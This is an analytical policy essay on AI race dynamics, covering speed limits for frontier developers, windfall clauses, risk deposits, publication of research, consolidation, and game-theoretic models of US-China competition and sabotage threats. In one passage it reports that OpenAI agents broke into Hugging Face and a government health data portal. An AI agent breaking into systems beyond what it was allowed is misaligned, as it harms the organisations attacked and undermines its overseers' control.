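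The most concrete evidence is about which developers a law would cover. Hot Air repeats a claim that Anthropic circulated a sample bill in Congress that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 calculations, although today's leading models take about 10^27. If that is accurate, the law would cover models trained with as little as a hundredth of the computing power of today's leading models. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher than the bill does. UA.News also reports that a draft bill Anthropic promoted leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it.

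Raising the threshold may not satisfy smaller companies. According to an analysis in Lawfare, startups dispute whether exemptions for companies with less than $500 million in revenue spare them the burden of compliance.

According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are already wary of the industry. This is only partly reassuring, because the public debate is about whether to slow AI down, and few people follow the definitions in a draft bill, where a company could gain the most.

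A speed limit can hurt the leading developers most if Congress defines the frontier narrowly. Suppose only companies with the most capable models have to wait 90 days. Their research slows while a startup a year behind keeps working at full speed and catches up. If the threshold is low enough to cover the startup, the startup has to wait too and has less money to pay for audits, so the rule can protect leaders such as Anthropic from competitors.

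Hot Air also claims that people with financial or personal ties to Anthropic would dominate the auditing of its rivals. It offers little evidence for this, but the risk of biased auditors is real in a field with few experts. Amodei's plan allows evaluators to come directly from the government. A law could also bar evaluators with a financial interest in an AI company and have the agency assign evaluators, so that companies can't choose their own.

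### A regulator that errs or abuses its power

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could shut it down. An official could block a company for criticising the president, or approve a dangerous model because its owner was a political ally. Even an honest agency could misunderstand a test result.

Amodei had answered part of this objection in June. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) explains that his proposal would have limited the power to block models to four areas of risk, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November he still wanted a defined administrative process, but his fifth principle would let an agency choose capability thresholds and block models even if they posed no imminent danger. That would give officials more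 discretion than the June proposal, so his June answer only partly addresses the objection to the November one.

A fixed waiting period is safer in the hands of a poor regulator than the power to block individual models, because a mistake in its length affects every company. The leading developers are usually a few months apart at most, so an official who wrongly blocked one company's model for three months could decide which company led the industry. If the agency wrongly extended the waiting period for everyone from 90 to 180 days, and new models made research 1.5 times as fast, every frontier company would lose about another month, but none would fall behind another.

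Some dangers still require an agency with the power to block a model, since one that can't be kept inside its test environment shouldn't stay in use just because its waiting period is over. Congress could limit abuse by requiring the agency to publish its thresholds before companies reach them, give written reasons for each block and decide within a set time. Companies could then appeal to a court, which would check the decision against the published thresholds. The block should stay in force during an urgent appeal, because a company that wins can go back to using its model, while a catastrophe during the appeal couldn't be undone.

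## Can the reward for coming first be made smaller?

A speed limit doesn't reduce the reward for coming first, so every company still has a reason to get around it. Governments and companies could also try to reduce that reward by narrowing the gap between the value of first and second place. Armstrong and colleagues' model calls this gap "enmity". The safety level a leader can keep is its lead divided by the enmity, so halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety until it reaches the maximum.

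It also helps if a small lead matters less. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. In Gan's model, making a head start half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value has about the same effect. A government might reduce the advantage of a small lead by making it easy for customers to switch whenever a better model appears.

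Developers respond to the reward they expect, so a measure that will reduce it in ten years slows them now only if they believe the measure will last.

### Giving away part of the winnings

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies make a binding promise to donate a meaningful part of their profits if AI makes them extraordinarily rich. The suggested threshold is about 1% of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion a year. A company that expects to earn an extra $100 billion a year by coming first would therefore owe little or nothing. The clause matters to developers who expect far more than that, and they have the most reason to cut back on safety.

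O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that it could also make the race safer.

In the earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the winner must donate half its gains to causes that both teams value 80% as much as their own success, it gets 0.5 from what it keeps and 0.4 from the donations, or 0.9 in total. The loser gets 0.25 from what the winner keeps and 0.4 from the donations, or 0.65. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, and dividing it by the winner's 0.9 gives a new enmity of 0.28. The leader can now keep a safety level of 0.72, so the chance of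 disaster falls to 28%.

| Share of the winnings donated | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 60% |
| 25% | 0.39 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.28 | 28% |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0% |

The 50% pledge raises the leader's expected value from 0.4 to 0.65 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.47, because it makes a safe outcome much more likely. Bova and colleagues find that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and benefit most when the race is most dangerous. Companies also rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

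The clause's effect on safety depends heavily on which causes receive the donations. If both teams thought the donations were wasted, the clause would reduce the value of success by the same proportion for each of them and would not affect safety. It would also have no effect if the winner chose the causes and valued them as highly as its own gains, while the loser valued them at only 0.5, because the winner would still get 1 and the loser 0.5.

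*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers. A chief executive who owns few shares might care more about directing a trillion dollars of donations than about earning the same sum for shareholders. For that person, the clause increases the reward for coming first. O'Keefe and colleagues would have a separate body distribute the money and protect it from improper influence. This would help if the managers had no say in who ran that body.

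A company might also fear that signing alone would drive its investors to a rival that keeps all its profits. Bova and colleagues deal with this by having the obligations begin only when every competitor has signed. But a single developer that expects to win easily could then block the clause by refusing to sign.

### A winner too powerful to hold to its promise

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter version of the proposal, says the promise must take effect before any company has a serious prospect of such profits. At that stage the promise has a low expected cost, because the windfall will probably never come. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the low expected cost is also why American corporate law would let directors agree to it.

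The company's incentives change completely if the windfall comes. Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, points out in *On the windfall clause* that lawyers have to write the clause today on a small budget, and it then has to survive "a multi-trillion dollar search for loopholes". By then, different people may be running the company. Leike compares the search to the way big internet companies avoid most taxes.

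The courts might not help much even if the company openly broke its promise. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* warns that a developer could argue that the other party's losses were too remote a possibility at signing to be compensated. It recommends stating in the contract that both sides consider such AI a real possibility, ensuring that the contract is not a pure gift, and making the main remedy a court order to pay what the company promised.

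Better drafting helps only if the winner still obeys the courts. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The clause is therefore least reliable when the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is the outcome rivals fear most. If both teams in the example think the winner has a 50% chance of breaking a 50% pledge, it affects them no more than a 25% pledge would, and the chance of disaster rises from 28% to 49%.

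Tan considers a more direct kind of sharing, in which the runner-up gets part of the gains. In his model, the runner-up's share that removes the incentive to deploy too early is (1 − p)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − p)D), where *p* is the chance that AGI is safe, *D* is the damage from ruin to each player and *I* is the cost of deployment. If AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy, the runner-up needs a third of the gains when ruin does 20 in damage to each player and 45% when it does 100, so the split has to be almost equal for a severe catastrophe.

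Paying the runner-up shrinks the reward for coming first more efficiently than giving to charity. Each dollar the winner pays the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two dollars, while a dollar given to a cause neither company cares about narrows it by one. However, a profit-sharing agreement between competitors could break antitrust law, and the runner-up would face the same problem of collecting from a very powerful winner.

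### Publishing the research

Gan considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings at once. All of them would work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead. Speed would no longer affect who won the prize, and the contest would disappear.

The hazard externality would disappear too. Suppose one of three developers does enough extra research to bring its own AGI forward by a month. If it keeps the findings private, it gains the whole month and adds a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up by a month together. If all three share the findings, the research brings each one's AGI forward by a third of a month. The developer then adds as much danger as before but gains only a third as much time, so it faces the same trade-off between speed and danger as under a common rule. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%, as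 it does under the common rule.

In Gan's model, openness slows a technology down, contrary to the usual expectation, because a company that pays for a discovery gives it to its rivals immediately. Capability research would almost stop, so a company that wanted faster progress would be strongly tempted to keep its best findings private. Any private research would bring back part of the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, so companies will probably resist publishing most during a race, when it would do the most good.

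Delayed publication also brings back some of the competition. If companies published their findings four months late, the average lag of open-weight models in 2026, one of them could hold a four-month head start. In Gan's three-firm contest, that head start raises a firm's chance of winning from 33% to about 40%.

Foreign rivals are a further difficulty that Gan leaves out of the model. A foreign developer could combine its own unpublished discoveries with everything the others publish. A government could limit sharing to domestic companies, but thousands of employees at several companies would then know each secret, giving spies more ways to get it.

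Gan's estimate of the danger covers misaligned AI but not misuse. Tan's list of disasters that could serve as a warning includes terrorists or other groups using open-source models to make new pathogens. Companies could reduce this danger by publishing their methods but keeping their models' weights private, since only an organisation with many chips could then rebuild the models. This protection would weaken as chips became cheaper.

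Publishing methods narrows the gap between companies, whereas publishing test scores only lets rivals see how far behind they are. Publishing methods also immediately changes what companies expect to gain from coming first, since a company gives up its head start as soon as it publishes. Nobody has to trust a future winner, although each company needs to know that its rivals are publishing too.

### Charging developers for the risk

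In Tan's model, catastrophe doesn't deter either player because both suffer equally whichever of them deploys. A penalty that falls only on the player that deploys unsafe AGI can deter that player. If the winner takes everything and the penalty is *P*, a player deploys once AGI is worth more than (I + (1 − p)P) ÷ p.

In the earlier example, deployment costs 10, AGI is safe half the time and ruin does 100 in damage to each player. Without a penalty, a player deploys once AGI is worth more than 20. For the two players together, deployment is worthwhile only above 220, because ruin would do 200 in damage. A penalty of 200 raises the player's threshold to 220. Tan finds that, in general, the penalty must be twice the damage to each player, or 2D, to make the two thresholds equal. Smaller penalties still help. For example, a penalty of 30 raises the threshold from 20 to 50.

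Ordinary liability can't provide a penalty of this size. A company with $500 billion in assets can pay at most 5% of $10 trillion in damages, so it has little financial reason to prevent the rest. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company from causing accidents it expects to survive, but a court can collect only after the harm, and after an existential catastrophe there would be, as Tan puts it, "no one alive to pay out".

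Tan would therefore make the developer hand over money before it deploys. An independent custodian could hold the deposit in escrow, or a separate legal entity could hold it as part of a catastrophe bond. The developer would lose the deposit if it deployed its AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. This would give it a reason to be careful before deployment. But Tan's formula assumes that the developer pays when its AGI is unsafe, and under this scheme it pays when its AGI is uncertified. If the certifier was lenient, a company could deploy a dangerous system and still get its deposit back.

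Tan also admits that nobody could deposit 2*D*, because *D* is the cost of global ruin. He thinks deposits work best for severe disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer that expects to win everything may be willing to lose its deposit. If it values the prize at $10 trillion, a $50 billion deposit is half a percent of that. Tan therefore recommends combining deposits with a way of sharing the prize.

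Compulsory insurance would spread the payments over time and give insurers a reason to check a developer's precautions. A developer would pay a higher premium if its insurer thought it was careless, so the insurance would affect its decisions now. But every policy has a payout limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and the policy pays up to $10 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $100 million. A premium based on that payout would charge the developer for just 1% of the expected damage.

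*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should already lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, since a safer product is often a better one. Companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, for which insurers would have almost no claims history. An insurer could require this research as a condition of cover, but it would have only a weak reason to do so because its own losses would be capped.

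A tax on risk avoids the limits of both insurance and lawsuits, because a government can collect it every year without waiting for a disaster. *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, an undated sketch based on Tan's model, proposes taxing acceleration and spending the money on alignment research. The main difficulty is estimating how much risk each company causes, and a government would need the same estimate to cap the risk.

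In Gan's main case, where the risk at full speed is 75%, a perfect tax would make each developer count all the hazard from its own research, lowering the risk to 33%. Removing the contest would lower it to 12%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the tax does slightly better, lowering it to about 8%, compared with about 10% for removing the contest. A government that thinks the danger is very high should therefore put more effort into reducing the reward for coming first, while one that thinks it is moderate has at least as much reason to tax the risk.

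### Fewer competitors, or a more careful one

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. Limits on resources can backfire when there are few firms, but a limit on chips takes effect immediately, whatever developers believe about the reward for coming first.

Consolidation reduces the number of rivals a company faces. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to about 28. By the same formulas, a single developer would go as slowly as developers under a common rule. But Gan's developers each keep their own computing power, whereas merged companies would combine theirs. Twice as many chips would make the merged company's research about 1.4 times as fast if it kept using the same share of them, so a merger might slow the takeoff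 less than these figures suggest.

A government could also build AGI itself and put safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private competitors to be more cautious. UChicago Harris adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. Private companies would become more cautious only if they believed that the project could reach AGI and would stay cautious itself, and a government that feared a foreign rival might well order the project to speed up.

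Having fewer developers also concentrates power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but extreme outcome in which the leading companies control much of the world's cognitive labour. These companies could cut off a country's access to AI, which he compares to a national strike, or ruin a business they disliked by refusing to serve it. He warns that rule by an AI oligarchy might not be much better than a catastrophe caused by AI itself, and sees competition policy as a critical defence.

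How much concentration is worth accepting depends on how much danger it removes. By Gan's figures, going from three developers to two raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 47%, which is an improvement even if concentrated power ruined two fifths of the futures that avoided catastrophe. But if having one fewer developer cut the risk only from 10% to 8%, an added 3% chance of permanent tyranny would outweigh the benefit. Consolidation is also harder to reverse than a tax or a common rule, because a company that controls much of the economy can resist a government that later wants to break it up.

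The prospect of consolidation can even intensify the race. If a government announced that in three years it would license only two developers, every company would have a new reason to hurry. The government could reduce this pressure by choosing the two for their safety records instead of the capability of their models.

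## Does competition between states change the answer?

Competition between states limits how long a government can hold back its own developers, but it still allows delays of some months. An American law can't bind a company in China, so many people in Washington conclude that the United States has to go as fast as it can.

### Why a state might race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in a 2024 forecast that reportedly influenced American policymakers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world will be at stake. They trace this view to four assumptions:

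- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or probably will.

If all four are true, an authoritarian state that won could spread its system across the world and make it permanent.

The argument for racing is most persuasive if the rival will race whatever the United States does. A badly built Chinese AGI would endanger Americans too, so holding back would remove only the danger from American development and would make the United States more likely to lose. If American developers are also more careful than Chinese ones, an American victory makes everyone safer. Supporters add that slowing down may do little for safety, because researchers need powerful models to study and may also need to use them to do the research.

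There is some evidence that China won't wait. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. As *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts, critics at the American Enterprise Institute replied that shortly after the call, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

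American officials still talked this way in November 2026. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We must stay ahead" and President Trump as saying "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Bessent also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

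Bessent's claim about attacks is wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal. Chinese developers may still be less careful than American ones, but anyone who uses that difference to justify racing needs better evidence than Bessent gave.

### Why racing may not be in a state's interest

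Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that states act in their own interest but argue that racing doesn't serve that interest. They begin with payoffs that a supporter of racing might choose. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

They change two of these numbers. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the rest.

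Racing makes safety research less useful. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results help only if a developer can stop when a test shows danger. Racing also leaves less time for the work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before a stronger one replaces it.

Other dangers, such as misuse and preventive war, would remain even if researchers learned to make AI do exactly what its developers intend. AI might also help a country find an enemy's nuclear submarines, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that now discourages a first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports disagreement about whether AI could do this, but warns that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to launch in a crisis. Avoiding such a war takes negotiation,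 which AI can't speed up much.

With the new payoffs, a country facing a restrained rival gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse in the table and sometimes better, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race if its choice didn't affect the rival's.

The case against racing therefore depends on that effect. Suppose there were an 80% chance that China would race if the United States raced, and a 20% chance if the United States held back. The United States would then have an expected payoff of 2.4 from holding back and 1.4 from racing. If the chance were 50% either way, its expected payoff would be 1.5 from holding back and 2 from racing. With these payoffs, holding back is better only if it reduces China's chance of racing by more than a third.

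Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, which they chose to show how the outcomes rank. Their numbers also leave out the possibility that a catastrophe such as human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If a mutual race would be worse for a country than losing to its rival, the country should hold back even when the rival races.

American restraint can influence China only if China hasn't already committed to racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the evidence on its investments showed that it was racing to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, still concludes that China doesn't appear determined to race to superintelligence. Alibaba's plan is evidence of only one company's ambitions, and a government can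 support a strong AI industry without putting speed ahead of everything else. However, Chinese leaders could quickly change their minds if they came to believe what Trump says about winning.

### When restraint becomes possible

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, models when two countries would choose not to accelerate AGI development. It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing what the other will choose.

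The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the restrained country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, to account for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons or war.

As an illustration, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%. The table gives each country's expected payoff for a low and a high cost.

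| Choices | Cost of 5 | Cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 77 for that country, 53 for the other | 62 for that country, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

When the cost is 5, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 65 each instead of the 70 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 20, a country whose rival holds back gets 70 by holding back too and only 62 by accelerating. Mutual restraint can then last, but each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to, which makes this a coordination game.

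Leaving aside the danger, a country that accelerates against a restrained rival expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 12 in the example. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below this gain and in a coordination game if it is above.

With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c. This threshold is 60% when c is 20 and 20% when c is 60. In a prisoner's dilemma it is above 100%, so a country shouldn't hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

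Countries need less trust in each other when a precaution takes little time. If accelerating raises a country's chance of being first only from 50% to 52%, the expected gain falls from 12 to 1.2. If the precaution still prevents a loss of 5 when both countries take it, each needs to believe only that the other is more than 24% likely to take it. Two countries that could never agree to a long pause might therefore agree to test their models for dangerous abilities.

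Abraham and colleagues assume that the expected harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by joining an accelerating rival. They acknowledge that this may be wrong. If a second country's acceleration raised the expected harm by more than 12, each country in the example would do better to hold back even if the other was certain to accelerate.

### What verification changes

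Verification means checking whether a country is keeping an agreement. In a coordination game, it can give each country enough confidence in the other's restraint to hold back too. It can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if the countries choose their pace repeatedly and each can punish the other for accelerating.

Abraham and colleagues study this with a version of the model in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The country that breaks the agreement gains an advantage for one round but then faces a more dangerous race. If the choice of pace doesn't affect the countries' income before AGI arrives, restraint lasts as long as *c* exceeds the gain from accelerating times the chance that AGI arrives in that round.

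A round is effectively the time a country needs to discover that its rival is cheating. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, the gain from accelerating is 12 and the loss is 5. If each country can detect cheating within a month, the expected gain is 5% of 12, or 0.6, which is less than the loss, so the agreement holds. If detection takes a year, the chance that AGI arrives first is 46%. The expected gain is then 5.5, which exceeds the loss, so the agreement fails. As AGI gets closer, inspectors have to find violations sooner to keep the agreement in place.

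The two countries in the model agree about the costs and benefits of AGI. Real governments might not, and a shared inspection system won't help much if one of them thinks the danger is trivial.

### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* focuses on how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be. The paper is about superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant domains. In its model, a leading country and a follower each choose to pause or race. If they make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between them. A country that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 on the scale for this gap, but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

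A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0, and *C* is how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe defeat. Depending on *C* and the capability gap, the countries are in one of four "worlds":

- In Preemption, both countries race because each fears defeat more than catastrophe.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects a race.
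- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

Self-interest always supports a moratorium in Safe Harmony and can support one in Trust. The ranges below follow from the paper's formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty about how much capability superintelligence requires.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
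|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When the countries are level, each would pause regardless of what the other did only if it thought a catastrophe was about nine times as bad as victory is good. A country with a large lead would pause much more readily because it would probably still win. With a gap of 0.2, pausing while the follower races lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%. The follower is harder to persuade to pause because it has little chance of winning unless it races. A leader in this position could take a precaution that required less time than its lead and stay ahead, but it couldn't expect the follower to do the same.

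A moratorium is easier to sustain when winning offers less advantage over losing. If a safe defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, evenly matched countries could sustain a mutual pause once *C* passed 0.8 rather than 1.6.

The 15% risk figure is a judgment based on surveys of researchers, and the paper gives no calculation for it. According to the paper, median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. But in the large 2023 survey, at least 38% of researchers gave a chance of 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome, and an earlier survey put the total chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. The survey questions were also about advanced AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of the danger that a country adds by racing instead of pausing.

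Changing the figure moves the boundaries in both directions, because the model uses the same number for the danger of racing and the speed it provides. For level countries, Trust runs from 2.9 to 5.2 at a 5% risk and from 0.6 to 21 at a 30% risk. A higher risk makes mutual restraint easier but makes a country more reluctant to pause alone, since a racing rival would gain more ground.

A government's decision depends on how bad it believes a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that concern is rising, and cites a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is safe. It also cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which the US government has since revoked. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November 2026 but added that it needed careful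 watching. If that is his real estimate of the danger, the United States is probably still in Preemption.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A government that doesn't trust its rival to hold back could threaten to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. If one country seemed close to building superintelligence, others would sabotage the project secretly, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its datacentres. Each country would expect this and so wouldn't try to build superintelligence.

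The threat could let a domestic safety rule last longer, because a country that could reliably stop a rival's final push would have less to fear from falling a few months behind. The threat also makes racing less attractive, since a country that raced ahead would become the target.

The main objection is that an attack could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotage and hacking may stop working as companies improve their security, perhaps with AI that finds and repairs weaknesses. A government would then have only missiles left. It might also fire them because it wrongly believed that a datacentre was training a dangerous model.

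The threat works only if each side believes the other considers advanced AI dangerous enough to risk a war over. If Chinese leaders thought American officials wanted to win the race and didn't fear the technology, they might ignore an American warning or treat it as an attempt to hold China back.

Sabotage would also delay rivals for only a limited time. Attacks on large datacentres can't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, and as algorithms and chips improved, developers could train dangerous models in smaller or more scattered facilities. Racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which policy is riskier. A government shouldn't delay domestic development for long on the assumption that it can stop rivals later by bombing their datacentres.

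### How long the American lead could last

Trump says the United States leads "by a lot". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, agrees that it is ahead but told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

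On those figures, each month of an American halt would close the gap by only 10 to 20 days. Amodei's 90-day waiting period would delay each model by about 30 days if new models made research 1.5 times as fast. Over three models in a row, the delay would add up to three months, or about a quarter of the year that China needs. If new models made research five times as fast, the total delay would be seven months, or about 60% of the year.

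A domestic rule can therefore delay each model by some weeks, with perhaps several months of delay in total, without giving up the lead. A delay of more than a year would probably give it up unless China slowed down too. The calculation assumes that China can't steal the leading models and doesn't speed up in response. It also treats slower American progress during a delay as a halt, which probably underestimates how much of the lead would be lost, since China would still have new models to learn from.

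Limits on chip exports could let developers delay for longer. In November, the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, the company's second tier. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* cites Bessent as saying that China's own chips are "probably many years behind" and that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s. On 16 November, the Commerce Department also restricted China's access to advanced chips in other countries' datacentres, where Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power.

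Although China is years behind in chips, it isn't years behind in models, so a government shouldn't base the length of a safety delay on the chip gap. The gap may matter more if AI takes over AI research, since running artificial researchers will require a great many chips. If the new restrictions have a large effect, it will take time to show up in Chinese models. Officials could start with a short delay and lengthen it if those models fall further behind.

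Export limits can also provoke the competition that a government wants to reduce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as one of the two main aims of a racing country, so Chinese officials could reasonably take the limits as a sign that the United States is racing. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. Adopting a domestic speed limit along with the export limits might help convince Beijing that Washington wanted time for safety work.

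### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In September they added a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and planned to hold the next round of talks by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports a similar account from China's foreign ministry. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share.

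In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision made with AI, but VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither government described any limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the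 G20 summit in Miami.

The talks so far don't justify a longer domestic delay, because neither country has promised to slow down. But the talks could still make accidents less dangerous. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the break-in wasn't a deliberate attack.

The incident channel depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other, and would probably need technical staff. An American reporting law would therefore help international cooperation while barely slowing any developer.

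A long delay would require rival governments to have a way to check each other's progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the Cold War as evidence that rivals can cooperate on dangerous weapons. AI is harder to inspect because its capabilities can't be counted the way missiles can. Large datacentres and advanced chips are easier to count, so an early agreement could limit the computing power used for capability research. Inspectors would need enough access to tell this research from ordinary service to customers, and that access would make both governments worry about spying.

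A country caught breaking the agreement would have to face some penalty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but say there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to deter a country that expects AGI to bring it a decisive advantage. Other countries could also threaten to start racing again, but carrying out that threat would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to remove.

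Congress can pass a domestic rule without waiting for such a treaty. It could set a waiting period that fits within the present lead, and let an agency lengthen it once inspectors can confirm that China is following a similar one.
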